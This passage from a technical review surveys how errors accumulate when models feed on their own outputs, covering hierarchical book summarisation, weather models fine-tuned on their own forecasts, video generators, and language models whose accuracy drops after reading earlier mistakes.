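The main test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model had 175 billion parameters, and its summaries were on average much worse than the human ones, though over 5% of them scored 6 and over 15% scored 5.

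Whole-book summaries also scored well below the summaries from any single kind of task in the tree. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to errors accumulating from level to level. That is probably right, but raters also judged the two by different standards. Raters of whole-book summaries had read the book, while raters of single tasks compared a summary only with the text the model had received.

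Training on the full tree was no better than training on the first subtree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. The team used the earlier, better one for two further tests. BookSum compares summaries with human-written ones. NarrativeQA asks questions about books and film scripts, which a separate model answered from the summaries. Higher is better on every measure:

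| | First subtree | Full tree |
|---|---|---|
| BookSum, ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 43.19 | 41.51 |
| BookSum, ROUGE-2 (shared word pairs) | 10.63 | 10.46 |
| BookSum, ROUGE-L (shared word order) | 17.10 | 16.88 |
| BookSum, BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 0.178 | 0.182 |
| NarrativeQA, ROUGE-L | 21.55 | 21.03 |
| NarrativeQA, BLEU-1 | 22.27 | 21.82 |
| NarrativeQA, BLEU-4 | 4.24 | 3.87 |
| NarrativeQA, METEOR | 10.58 | 10.52 |

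The first-subtree model was slightly ahead on seven of the eight measures, although it had never trained on a task above height 1. On BookSum, both models beat the earlier systems, the best of which had a ROUGE-1 score of 39.46.

These figures come from joining the summaries one level below the top, so they don't measure the effect of the final step. For NarrativeQA, the team also tried the full-tree model's final summary on its own, and ROUGE-L fell from 21.03 to 18.47. Some of that drop is because the final summary is shorter.

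### Why the full tree did not help

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues offer several explanations, with varying amounts of evidence:

| Possible cause | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Shift in the inputs | They did not measure it. |
| Poor inputs higher up make the labels unreliable | Labellers agreed with each other less when the input summaries were less coherent. The effect on the trained model is a guess. |
| Reinforcement learning used the wrong mix of tasks | Only about a third of its tasks were leaves, compared with about nine in ten when the system summarises a book. The best full-tree model was worse at low heights and better higher up than the best first-subtree model. |
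| Too little tuning of the largest models | They tuned these models little because of the cost, and did not test whether more would have helped. |
| A bug, or chance differences between runs | They could not rule out either. |

The mix of tasks could explain why gains on higher tasks did not improve the whole summary, since leaves are the most numerous tasks and all the others depend on them. It explains the last model's decline less well, because that model scored worse at every height. Behaviour cloning and the reward model had not become noticeably worse on the lower tasks, so the team suspected the reinforcement learning but had no good hypothesis.

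### Errors the labels did not penalise

One of the test books, *In an Instant*, follows the ghost of a girl called Finn, who dies in a car crash that her friend Mo survives. In a summary that scored 2 out of 7, Mo dies in the crash and then attends a wedding. A labeller judging the level above the leaf summaries sees only those summaries. If the mistake first appeared there, a summary that repeated Mo's death would look more accurate to the labeller than one that corrected it.

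Labels of this kind train each stage to be faithful to its input, including any errors in it. They can reduce the errors a stage adds, but they don't train it to detect inherited ones. The reinforcement learning had the same limitation because it treated each task as a separate episode, so a leaf summary received no reward for including a small detail that turned out to matter 200 pages later.

The team would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the part of the book it covered, using the lower-level summaries only as an aid. They think this might have helped with accumulating errors, since labellers could have checked any contradictions against the book. But the models could not read that much text, and the change would have complicated the software and made the labellers' work harder.

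Even perfect labels would not have supplied context missing from the model's input. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the section given to the model included too little of the chapter, and the model wrote that the character was asked for "her hand in marriage".

### Returning to the source text

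Later language models could summarise and merge without special training. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to summarise 100 recent books, both by merging summaries of each book's parts in a tree and by updating a running summary from start to finish. Readers marked 353 confusing passages in the tree summaries and 840 in the running summaries.

One likely reason is the number of rewrites. A book of average length had about 46 chunks, so a detail from the first one could be lost in any of about 45 updates, compared with a few merges in the tree. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) makes the same argument for merging passages found by a search. Merging N passages into M one at a time can rewrite a passage N − M times, while merging them in pairs, layer by layer, limits this to about log₂(N/M). When 64 passages are merged into 4, merging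 in pairs reduces the maximum from 60 rewrites to 4.

The readers in Chang and colleagues' study did not see the books, so their counts of problems measure how confusing a summary is, not how accurate it is. The tree also did slightly worse on one type of problem, contradictions within the summary.

In *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, Ou and Lapata (2025) argue that repeated merging can amplify false statements, since each merge is based only on the previous summaries. They propose giving the merging steps sentences or passages from the original document, which can either *support* the summaries, so that the model reads both, or *replace* them.

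They tested this with Llama 3.1 models on 194 books and 151 sets of US court documents, all over 100,000 tokens long. The first two columns below show a score for how well the facts in a summary match those in an expert's. The last shows the share of claims in the summary of one novel that a manual check found to be correct. All the figures are for the 70-billion-parameter model, with the passages chosen by a program that extracts important sentences:

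| Input to the merging steps | Books | Court documents | Correct claims, one novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 42.2 | 48.2 | 59.1% |
| Summaries and source sentences | 45.6 | 49.7 | 72.7% |
| Source sentences only | 23.5 | 42.7 | 48.8% |
| No merging (the document, cut to fit) | 35.2 | 41.5 | 60.0% |

Adding source text to the summaries helped, but using source text alone did much worse than plain merging, especially for books. Extracted sentences tend to describe one event at length or include casual dialogue, which leaves less room for the rest of the plot. Measures that compare a summary with the source text rather than an expert's summary gave the opposite ranking, since a summary can be accurate about unimportant things. On one of these measures, a method that replaced the summaries with source text scored 78.4 for books, while plain merging scored 57.8.

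The manual check is weak evidence. The percentages in its first two rows are consistent with 22 claims per summary, which would make the difference three claims. The experiments show that source text improves the result, but they don't track individual false statements up the tree, so they don't show how much merging had amplified them. The gain does appear in both collections, and also with the smaller 8-billion-parameter model.

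Unlike retraining, source text can reduce *inherited* error, because it restores information that the summaries lost. *SPD-RAG* (2026), a system that answers questions from many documents, adopted the idea for its merging step. However, it describes the source text as replacing the summaries, which was the less successful version of the idea.

Models can now summarise many books without first summarising their parts. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) gave models the full text of novels as long as *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which is almost 600,000 tokens. Reading the whole book at once avoids any errors that intermediate summaries would have passed on.

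### Training on answers composed from parts

A tree can also produce training data. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues mention, but did not try, training a model with a long enough context to summarise a whole book directly. The tree's summaries could be the targets, but this makes sense only if they are better than what the model would write directly.

Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, analyse this choice for problems with right and wrong answers. A model answers the parts of a problem, a rule combines the answers into a label for the whole, and the model trains on that label. Let ε be the chance that at least one part is wrong, ξ the chance that the label would be wrong even if every part were right, and ρ the model's error rate when it answers the whole problem directly. The composed labels are more accurate than the direct answers whenever

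ε + ξ < ρ

This holds because a composed label can be wrong only if at least one part is wrong or the rule fails on correct parts.

The size of ε depends on how the errors in different parts overlap. If ten parts are each 90% accurate and all fail on the same problems, 90% of the labels are right. If their errors are independent, about 35% of the labels are right. If each part fails on a different tenth of the problems, all the labels could be wrong.

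In one experiment, small models learned to find routes through chains of rooms by training on labels made by joining their own routes through single rooms. They trained for 12 rounds, and the chains grew by one room each round. A model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms ended with an average accuracy of 80.9% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that began with 79.9% ended with 19.4%.

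A rule for combining partial answers can give a wrong result even when each part is correct. To add 1160 and 2245, one such rule adds 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105, then writes the results side by side as 33105 instead of 3405. Training on labels made this way helped at first and then made the model worse. The model improved again when sums that carry a digit between blocks were left out.

But removing bad labels can also leave gaps in the training data. When Shin and colleagues trained a language model to write chains of text-processing commands, it got 88% right if all the commands had appeared in training examples that combined several commands, but only 46% if none had, even though it had practised every command separately.

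Similar problems arise with book summaries, although these are not simply right or wrong. A leaf may describe an event incorrectly, which counts towards ε. The final summary can also miss something even when every leaf is sound, which counts towards ξ. For example, a good chapter summary of a mystery may omit a clue because it looks minor.

Imperfect labels can still be useful for starting training. In a task that applied five operations to a string of letters, a model trained only with reinforcement learning never produced a right answer, so it never received a reward. After brief training on composed labels, only 77% of which were correct, reinforcement learning steadily improved the model.

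### Single steps or whole tasks

The book summariser's labels and rewards all applied to single tasks. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skill at single steps carries over to multi-step tasks. One version of a language model trained on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list. Another trained on sequences of 5 to 10 operations and earned a reward only if the final result was right. Both versions trained for the same number of updates and were tested on sequences of up to 30 operations.

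Training on single operations improved performance on single operations but helped little with sequences, while training on sequences improved both. Part of this advantage may come from training on more operations, since each sequence contains several.

The difference was greatest in a task that, like summarising a book, splits into branches and merges their results. All the models did the task's single steps almost perfectly. On the whole task, the performance of the version trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero as the input grew. The other version did much better, though its performance also declined sharply.

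He, Li and colleagues explain this with a bound. If ε is now the error rate on single-step training tasks, the chance that a run of T steps fails is at most

C_T · ε

For each situation that occurs in correct runs, one can divide the expected number of times it occurs per run by its share of the single-step training data. C_T is the largest of these ratios. If training matches the runs perfectly, C_T equals T. Any mismatch makes it larger, even if the model has not yet made a mistake. If half the steps in a ten-step run involve long lists but only 5% of the training examples do, C_T is at least 5/0.05 = 100. An error rate of 0.1% then guarantees only a failure rate below 10%, compared with 1% for perfectly matched training.

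If a wrong first step always ruins the result, a model that usually completes whole tasks must usually get the first step right. Its error rate on the first step is at most its error rate on whole tasks, with no factor of T.

The book summariser needed training only on the first subtree to handle whole books, which does not contradict these findings because the first subtree already includes a merge and every higher task has much the same form. This is closer to training on short sequences and testing on long ones. The full-tree training never rewarded a low-level summary for its effect on the final one, so it was not whole-task training in the sense of this experiment. Whether such rewards would have helped is unknown.

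More capable base models also change which part of the tree needs training. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a root model divides a long input and calls models to work on the pieces. The developers treat those calls as ordinary requests that a general-purpose model can already handle, and consider the root's job the main thing to learn. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on filtered runs by a much larger one and report substantial gains. The OpenAI team started with the leaves because in 2021 their model could not yet summarise a page well enough for anyone to judge summaries at the next level.

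## Weather models fed their own forecasts

Developers of weather models can compare forecasts with an archive of what the weather actually did, while the people who judged book summaries could often compare them only with other summaries. A learned weather model receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment, as a grid of temperatures, winds and other quantities, and learns to predict the state one step later. To forecast further ahead, it uses each forecast as the next input, so only the first input comes from real data.

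### Errors and unfamiliar inputs

In *Nipping the Butterfly Effect in the Bud*, Cai and Lin (2026) studied this loop with Aurora, a Microsoft weather model they fine-tuned on the region around Taiwan. Each step apparently covers one hour, so a seven-day forecast takes 168 steps. They argue that error and covariate shift reinforce each other at every step.

They write the error at step t as

e_t ≈ (J_g + J_ε) · e_(t−1) + ε_t

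As in the earlier bound for pipelines, ε_t is the step's own error, but here the magnification L has two parts. J_g is the factor by which the real atmosphere magnifies a small difference, and J_ε is the extra magnification from the model's own flaws. Weather is chaotic, so even a perfect model would magnify an error in its starting state. In an invented example with a single quantity, suppose J_g is 1.10 and J_ε is 0.05. An early error then grows about 50-fold in 28 steps, compared with 14-fold if J_ε were zero.

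To show that the loop itself adds error, Cai and Lin compared it with direct forecasts, which cover the whole interval in one pass. The direct forecasts' error grew much more slowly, so the difficulty of predicting distant weather cannot explain all of the loop's error. But a direct forecast avoids both J_g and J_ε, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is mismatch error.

They also trained a small classifier to tell real states from one-step forecasts, using Aurora's internal representations of both. It was right almost 100% of the time, although the maps looked alike to experts. From the second step onwards, Aurora's inputs are therefore detectably different from real states, but this does not necessarily make the forecast worse.

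Finally, they measured how error and distance from real weather grow together. The distance is FID, the measure used for image generators, computed here on Aurora's internal representations:

| Hours ahead | Temperature error (°C) | Wind error (m/s) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.599 | 0.564 | 0.007 |
| 24 | 1.057 | 1.109 | 0.085 |
| 96 | 2.141 | 2.661 | 0.552 |
| 132 | 2.404 | 3.059 | 0.868 |
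| 168 | 2.609 | 3.266 | 1.105 |

The table seems to combine two models. Its errors at 168 hours match those that Cai and Lin report elsewhere for the model after their remedy, but its FID matches the model before the remedy. Error and FID would probably both rise for any single model too, but that alone wouldn't show that one causes the other. Changing the training inputs gives better evidence.

### Fine-tuning on one-step forecasts

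Cai and Lin's remedy, *self-output fine-tuning*, works as follows:

1. Train a model on real states until its one-step forecasts are good.
2. Freeze a copy of it. Give the copy the real state at, say, 11:00, and let it forecast 12:00.
3. Train the model to predict the real state at 13:00 from that forecast.

Fine-tuning took about 4 to 6 hours on eight GPUs, after about 24 hours for the first stage. The table shows the average temperature error after seven days, in degrees, for several ways of continuing the training:

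| Further training | Taiwan | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.029 | 5.250 | 5.296 |
| Through two steps | 2.898 | 4.828 | 5.075 |
| With stored forecasts as inputs (a replay buffer) | 2.728 | 4.566 | 4.729 |
| With random noise added to the inputs | 2.691 | 5.068 | 4.885 |
| Self-output fine-tuning | 2.609 | 4.762 | 4.657 |

Self-output fine-tuning reduced the error by 9 to 14%. It also reduced FID around Taiwan from 1.105 to 0.737, which supports the view that unfamiliar inputs were part of the problem. In Europe, however, the replay buffer did better on all four quantities that Cai and Lin tabulate. The comparison with multi-step training is limited because it used only two steps, far fewer than other developers use.

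The method can't make a poor model useful. Cai and Lin applied it to another design, Pangu-Weather, which they had trained from scratch on regional data. The seven-day temperature error fell from 29.4 to 27.9 degrees, which is still too large for a useful forecast.

Fine-tuning changes the model's forecasts, but the training inputs still come from the frozen copy, so they don't fully match the inputs the model receives in use. The book summariser had the same problem. A second round of fine-tuning with a new copy would bring the inputs up to date.

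### No record of what follows a forecast

DAgger would need an expert to predict what weather follows the model's forecast for 12:00. The archive has no record of this, because that exact state never occurred. A physics-based weather program could in principle start from the forecast, but this would take a lot of computing and pass the program's errors on to the model.

Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, proposed using the recorded data as the expert. Their method, *Data as Demonstrator*, first trains a model on pairs of consecutive real states. It then runs the model from real starting points and pairs each predicted state with the real state one step later. As in DAgger, it adds these pairs to the training data, retrains and repeats. Self-output fine-tuning resembles a single round of this method with one-step rollouts,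 except that it doesn't keep the original pairs.

Venkatraman (2017) explains the need for such labels with a pendulum on a string. A flawed model may predict a position that the string doesn't allow, and no experiment could show what happens from there. Data as Demonstrator reduced the multi-step error by 45% for a simulated pendulum, 57% for a pole balanced on a cart and 43% for a helicopter. With a different learning algorithm, the reduction for the helicopter was only 0.3%. *Machine-learning energy-preserving nonlocal closures for turbulent fluid flows and inertial tracers* (2021) describes using 20 rounds of the method to stabilise a learned model of turbulence.

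The method inherits DAgger's guarantee, which holds only if some model fits the combined data well. Venkatraman notes that the added pairs can conflict with the real ones, in which case there may be no such model.

### Correction or false dynamics?

Suppose a point moves around a circle of radius 1, making a quarter turn anticlockwise at each step. It goes from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and then to (−1, 0). If a model predicts the second position incorrectly, Data as Demonstrator pairs that prediction with the true third position, (−1, 0).

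If the model predicted (0, 1.2), the new pair is useful because it teaches the model to return to the circle. A plain quarter turn would take the point to (−1.2, 0) and preserve the error. No real example contradicts the new pair, because the real point never leaves the circle.

If the model predicted (0.6, 0.8), the pair is misleading, because that position is on the circle and the real next position is (−0.8, 0.6). A model trained to minimise squared error on equal numbers of both targets predicts their average, (−0.9, 0.3). This prediction is a turn of about 108 degrees instead of 90, and it lies inside the circle, about 0.95 from the centre.

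For weather, the first case resembles a forecast with slight distortions that no real atmosphere has. The second resembles a forecast with a realistic storm in the wrong place. Pairing that forecast with the real next state teaches the model to move storms towards where they should have been, although nothing in the input shows that they are misplaced. This hardly matters after one step, when the storm is still nearly in the right place, but after a week the storm may be far from it.

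Randomness causes the same problem even for a perfect model, as Huszár showed for scheduled sampling. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) makes the same point about methods like Data as Demonstrator. Weather follows deterministic laws, but small differences grow until forecast and reality have little in common, so training pairs from late in a long rollout are similarly mismatched.

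Talvitie tested the method in a simple shooting game, with a model that predicted each pixel from the pixels around it. When the targets had moving parts that the model couldn't predict, training on its own rollouts made it useful for planning, while ordinary training did not. Ordinary training did better when a perfect model was possible.

Long rollouts could also make training collapse. A badly wrong screen might show no target where the real next screen had one, so the model learned that targets can appear without any earlier sign of them, and it produced worse screens for the next round. Shorter rollouts gave better results. Using a separate model for each step, as in forward training, avoided the collapse but is impractical for a forecast with 168 steps.

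### Training through several steps

The other common remedies also use real later states as targets, but differ in how they produce the inputs:

| Method | Input to the step in training | Does training also adjust the steps that produced the input? |
|---|---|---|
| Data as Demonstrator | Forecasts from earlier rounds | No |
| Multi-step training | The current model's forecasts | Yes |
| Noise injection | Real states with random changes | There are no such steps |
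| Pushforward trick | The current model's forecast | No |
| Self-output fine-tuning | A frozen model's forecast | No |

*GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) used multi-step training for a global weather forecaster. The model reads two weather states six hours apart and predicts the next, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Training began with one-step forecasts and gradually extended them to 12 steps, or three days, with the loss averaged over all steps. Because the gradient passes back through every step, training can change an early forecast to make later ones more accurate. Multi-step training requires much more memory and computing than training on single steps.

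GraphCast had a lower error than HRES, the leading physics-based forecast, on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. Lam and colleagues also found that training the model over more consecutive forecast steps made its longer forecasts more accurate but blurrier.

Training on squared error causes this smoothing, as it does with spectrograms in speech synthesis. If a storm may pass either north or south of a town, the model forecasts a weak storm in both places. More details become unpredictable as the training rollout gets longer, so smoothing them away reduces the error more. *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models* (2024) tested this by training versions of one model on rollouts of 2 to 11 steps. More steps made forecasts more accurate by reducing their variance, as averaging many forecasts does.

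Lam and colleagues tested whether blur explained GraphCast's lead over HRES by applying the most favourable amount of blur to both systems. GraphCast still did better on 88.0% of the combinations, so blur explains little of its advantage. A forecast with a low average error can still be less useful to anyone who needs to know how strong a storm will be.

Beyond a certain point, more blur also stops reducing the error. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) reports that training through up to about seven steps reduced errors in longer forecasts but made six-hour forecasts slightly less accurate. With more steps, the error at 72 hours began to rise and errors further ahead levelled off, while the forecasts kept getting blurrier.

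Training a model on its own predictions doesn't always cause blur. In Venkatraman's tests on video of a fireplace, the ordinary model's rollouts faded into an average picture, while those from Data as Demonstrator stayed sharper. Cai and Lin don't measure blur directly in their weather forecasts, but the fall in FID suggests that smoothing alone doesn't explain the lower errors.

### Noise and the pushforward trick

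Noise injection avoids rollouts. Developers add random changes to a real state and train the model to predict the real next state, so it learns to shrink small errors. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues used this method in a learned physics simulator in 2020, with noise that built up like a random walk. Conditioning augmentation in image generators is similar.

In Cai and Lin's experiments, adding Gaussian noise reduced the seven-day temperature error around Taiwan by 11%, nearly as much as fine-tuning the model on its own outputs. But in Europe it raised the error from 5.531 to 5.837 degrees for temperature at an altitude of about 1.5 kilometres. Random noise doesn't have the same patterns as a model's own errors, which may be why it is less reliable.

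Brandstetter, Worrall and Welling (2022), in *Message Passing Neural PDE Solvers*, used the model's own errors instead. Their *pushforward trick* runs a learned simulator for two steps but computes the gradient only through the second, so the first step just supplies an input with realistic errors. They add the resulting loss to the ordinary one-step loss. Self-output fine-tuning is nearly the same method, but it uses a frozen model for the first step and omits the ordinary loss.

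Stopping the gradient saves computation, and Brandstetter and colleagues found that it also seemed to make training more stable. They aren't sure why, but suggest that training through the first step would make that step's errors too small to be useful for training. Cai and Lin's results are consistent with this, since their two-step training didn't stop the gradient and reduced the error around Taiwan by only 4%, compared with 14% for self-output fine-tuning. The two methods also used different losses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gradient.

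*BubbleML* (2023), a benchmark based on simulations of boiling, reports that training failed when every update used the pushforward trick, but worked when the chance of using it rose gradually, reaching 50% halfway through training. Early on, a model's predictions are presumably too poor to be useful inputs. The trick is still in use, for example in *FluxNet* (2026), which combines a loss on the first step with one on the last step of a longer rollout.

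Brandstetter and colleagues also had the model predict several time steps at once, so that it used its own output as input less often. This leaves fewer chances for errors to feed back, as action chunking does in robotics.

### Starting with the model's own predictions

Like scheduled sampling, these schedules begin with real inputs and introduce the model's own predictions later. *Flipped Classroom* (Teutsch and Mäder, 2022) found that the reverse order worked better on simulated chaotic systems. Its small recurrent networks first trained on their own predictions, and the share of inputs taken from the simulated data then rose from 0 to 100%.

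The table gives the forecast error as a percentage of the data's standard deviation. Each forecast covers one *Lyapunov time*, the time in which a small difference grows about 2.7-fold:

| System | Always correct inputs | Always own predictions | Correct inputs decreasing | Correct inputs increasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 34.5 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| Rössler | 0.74 | 0.098 | 0.083 | 0.019 |
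| Lorenz | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0.060 |
| Lorenz '96 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.7 |

Teutsch and Mäder tested six systems, and on each one the better of two increasing schedules reduced error by 25 to 81% compared with the better fixed method. Networks on increasing schedules also trained longer before they stopped improving, but they kept most of their advantage when compared after equal amounts of training.

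One possible explanation is that early training teaches the network to stay stable, and later training on correct inputs makes it precise. The targets also remain reasonable because forecasts over one Lyapunov time need not stray far from the real series. On measurements from a real laser, the gain was only 6% for 20-step forecasts but 26% for 200-step forecasts. Weather models are far larger and harder to train, so the reverse order may not suit them.

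### Video frames and tokens

Video generators that continue from their own frames have a similar problem. Self Forcing, a 2025 method, trains such a generator on its own rollouts with a larger model as teacher, so it doesn't need a recording of what should follow each generated frame. According to *On "Error Accumulation" in Causal AR World Models*, a blog post by a researcher in the field, these rollouts last only about 5 seconds, and the videos usually break down after about a dozen seconds. Errors that build up over 30 seconds can differ from those that build up over 5, so training on short rollouts doesn't necessarily prepare the model for long ones. The post also reports that videos from large commercial models hold up much longer, and that common subjects such as a city walk cause less drift, probably because the training data covers them better.

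Continuous outputs such as pixels and temperatures drift more readily than words because small errors stay in the next input. If a weather model predicts 14.3 degrees instead of 14.2, the next step starts from 14.3, and the error can grow exponentially over later steps. If a language model gives the word "rain" a probability of 0.55 instead of 0.60, it may still choose "rain", and its next input is then the same as it would have been without the error. Choosing from a fixed vocabulary removes many small errors in this way, but when the model does choose a wrong word, the error is no longer small, and the whole word becomes part of the next input.

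## Language models that read their own earlier mistakes

When a language model writes a wrong word or number, the mistake stays in its input for the rest of the run. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues tested three models on questions they often got wrong. The models then defended their wrong answers with false claims. When asked about these claims separately, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 identified 67%, 87% and 94% of them as false. Missing knowledge therefore can't explain most of the false claims, which followed from the wrong answers the models had already given.

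Over a long run, the same tendency could make errors more frequent as they accumulate. Testing this requires a task in which only the model's earlier mistakes vary.

### A running sum

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed such a task. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user names a word, and the model replies with the sum of the numbers for all the words named so far. If the user names "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the model should reply 88 and then 57. The user chooses the words and the dictionary supplies the numbers, so the model doesn't need to plan or use outside knowledge.

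The team measured two kinds of accuracy. *Task accuracy* is the share of runs without a mistake up to a given turn. *Turn accuracy* is the share of runs in which the model updates its previous total correctly at that turn, even if that total was already wrong. Suppose the model writes 67 instead of 57, and the next word, "doubt", has the value −64. A reply of 3 then counts as correct for turn accuracy, although the run has already failed the task.

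The models were Qwen3 (4 to 32 billion parameters) and Gemma3 (4 to 27 billion), all answering without written reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. The models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers. They struggled when they had to do both while keeping a running total.

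### The horizon formula

In the earlier calculation for independent errors that are never repaired, a model with accuracy p per step completes T steps with probability p to the power T. Setting this equal to a desired success rate s and solving for T gives

T = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 |
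| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 |

When a model's per-step accuracy p is high, the task length it can complete half the time is about 0.69/(1 − p) steps, so halving the error rate doubles that length. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that small gains on short tests can correspond to large gains on long tasks.

The formula doesn't fit the paper's results well. A horizon of 15 turns corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95.5%, but Qwen3-32B started out nearly perfect, so its accuracy must have fallen in later turns.

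Success rates can also depart from the formula for reasons unrelated to a model's own mistakes. *CODEWALK* (Fang, He and colleagues, 2026) builds harder programming tasks by combining existing ones. In the sharpest decline it reports, the strongest model solved 94% of single problems but only 35% of tasks that combined three. If errors were independent, it would have solved 83%. The combined problems interact, for example when a fix for one bug interferes with the fix for another, so a steep decline alone is not evidence that mistakes cause more mistakes.

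### Rewriting the history

Turn accuracy in the running-sum task could have fallen because the input grew longer or because it contained more wrong totals. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100. If all the replies are correct, any drop since the first turn comes from length. Comparing histories of the same length but different error rates shows the effect of the errors.

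Both causes lowered accuracy. At turn 100, it was below its initial level even after a flawless history, and it fell further as the share of wrong replies in the history rose. The researchers call the second effect *self-conditioning*.

Larger models were better at handling long histories, but no better at handling errors in them. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3, all with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy still dropped steadily as the history contained more errors.

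Unlike the cloned kart, a language model is familiar with such inputs, because its training text contains plenty of mistakes. A text with several mistakes probably contains more later on. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning has the same origin as a model's useful ability to learn from examples in its prompt, because in both cases the model produces a likely continuation. This would explain why size alone doesn't help. It would also mean that training on more flawed text won't fix the problem unless the right answer follows the flaws, as it does in DAgger's data.

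The team looked for similar behaviour in more realistic tasks by reading annotated failures of language-model agents. They estimate that self-conditioning resembled 20% of the failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates are rough because an agent that repeats a useless search may be copying its own history or may have failed to find a better approach, and nobody reran the tasks with the mistakes removed.

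### Reasoning before answering

Qwen3 can also run in a "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before replying, a behavior learned through reinforcement learning. In this mode, its accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier reply was wrong. Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add the values of four words at once when it answered directly, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, handled more than 100.

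Asking Gemma3, an ordinary model, to reason step by step did not have the same effect, and its accuracy still fell when its history contained worked steps with errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trains a model to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation. Another possible cause is that the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn fresh.

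Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Contextual Drag*. They tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and arithmetic puzzles. Each model attempted the problems once on its own and once after reading a strong model's wrong solution, which it was told to check before writing a correct one. The team kept only problems that strong models solved some of the time.

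A wrong draft typically lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, and by much more for some models. The best models lost little accuracy. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94.2% to 90.4%, but each did no worse with a wrong draft on at least one other competition set. The competition sets had only 10 to 21 problems each, so differences of a few points mean little.

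One might expect the drop to disappear once a model has been told that the draft is wrong, or has found this out itself. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AIME 2024:

| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft, labelled as wrong | Wrong draft that the model itself judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 25.0 | 53.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 28.5 |
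| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 76.9 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 48.8 | 49.0 |

The label helped some models, but none recovered fully, and GPT-OSS-120B did even worse with it. The results in the last column look better than they should, because a model is more likely to spot the error in problems it can solve anyway. Even so, only Nemotron-32B did better there than with no draft.

Labels did raise most models above their unaided scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Cheng and colleagues note that MMLU requires more knowledge than reasoning. A simpler explanation for the gain is that the label rules out one option.

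To see what the models took from the drafts, the team used the Game of 24, in which a player must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. They represented each expression as a tree and measured the difference between two expressions by the number of edits needed to turn one tree into the other. The models' solutions were closer to a wrong draft when the models had seen it than when they had not, even if the draft was labeled as wrong.

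### Why the results differ

Both studies tested Qwen3 in thinking mode, so the choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement. The tasks differ in ways that could.

In the running-sum task, the model's earlier mistakes are just numbers. The dictionary and all the user's words are still in the prompt, so a model can in principle work out the total without using its earlier replies. Sinha and colleagues read some of the reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. There is also only one way to do the task.

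In *Contextual Drag*, each draft is a complete argument about the same problem the model has to solve. Choosing an approach is much of the work in a hard competition problem, and a plausible wrong approach can influence that choice even after the model has rejected the draft's answer. When given a wrong draft on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3-32B scored 34.2% with an instruction to check the draft and 22.7% without it, so the instruction does not account for the draft's harmful effect.

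Reasoning may therefore protect a model more when it can rebuild the answer from reliable inputs by a known method than when the mistake suggests a method. Neither study tests this directly. One test would be to place wrong solutions to *other* problems before a hard question. If accuracy held up, the harm would come from the content of the draft rather than the mere presence of mistakes.

### A count that stays wrong

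Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tested Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, on an even simpler task. The model received a ledger of 400 records, one per message, and its own replies stayed in the history. For each record, it had to write how many records it had processed so far. It also had to either copy a code and add two numbers, or report that the code had appeared before. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps on either of two computers.

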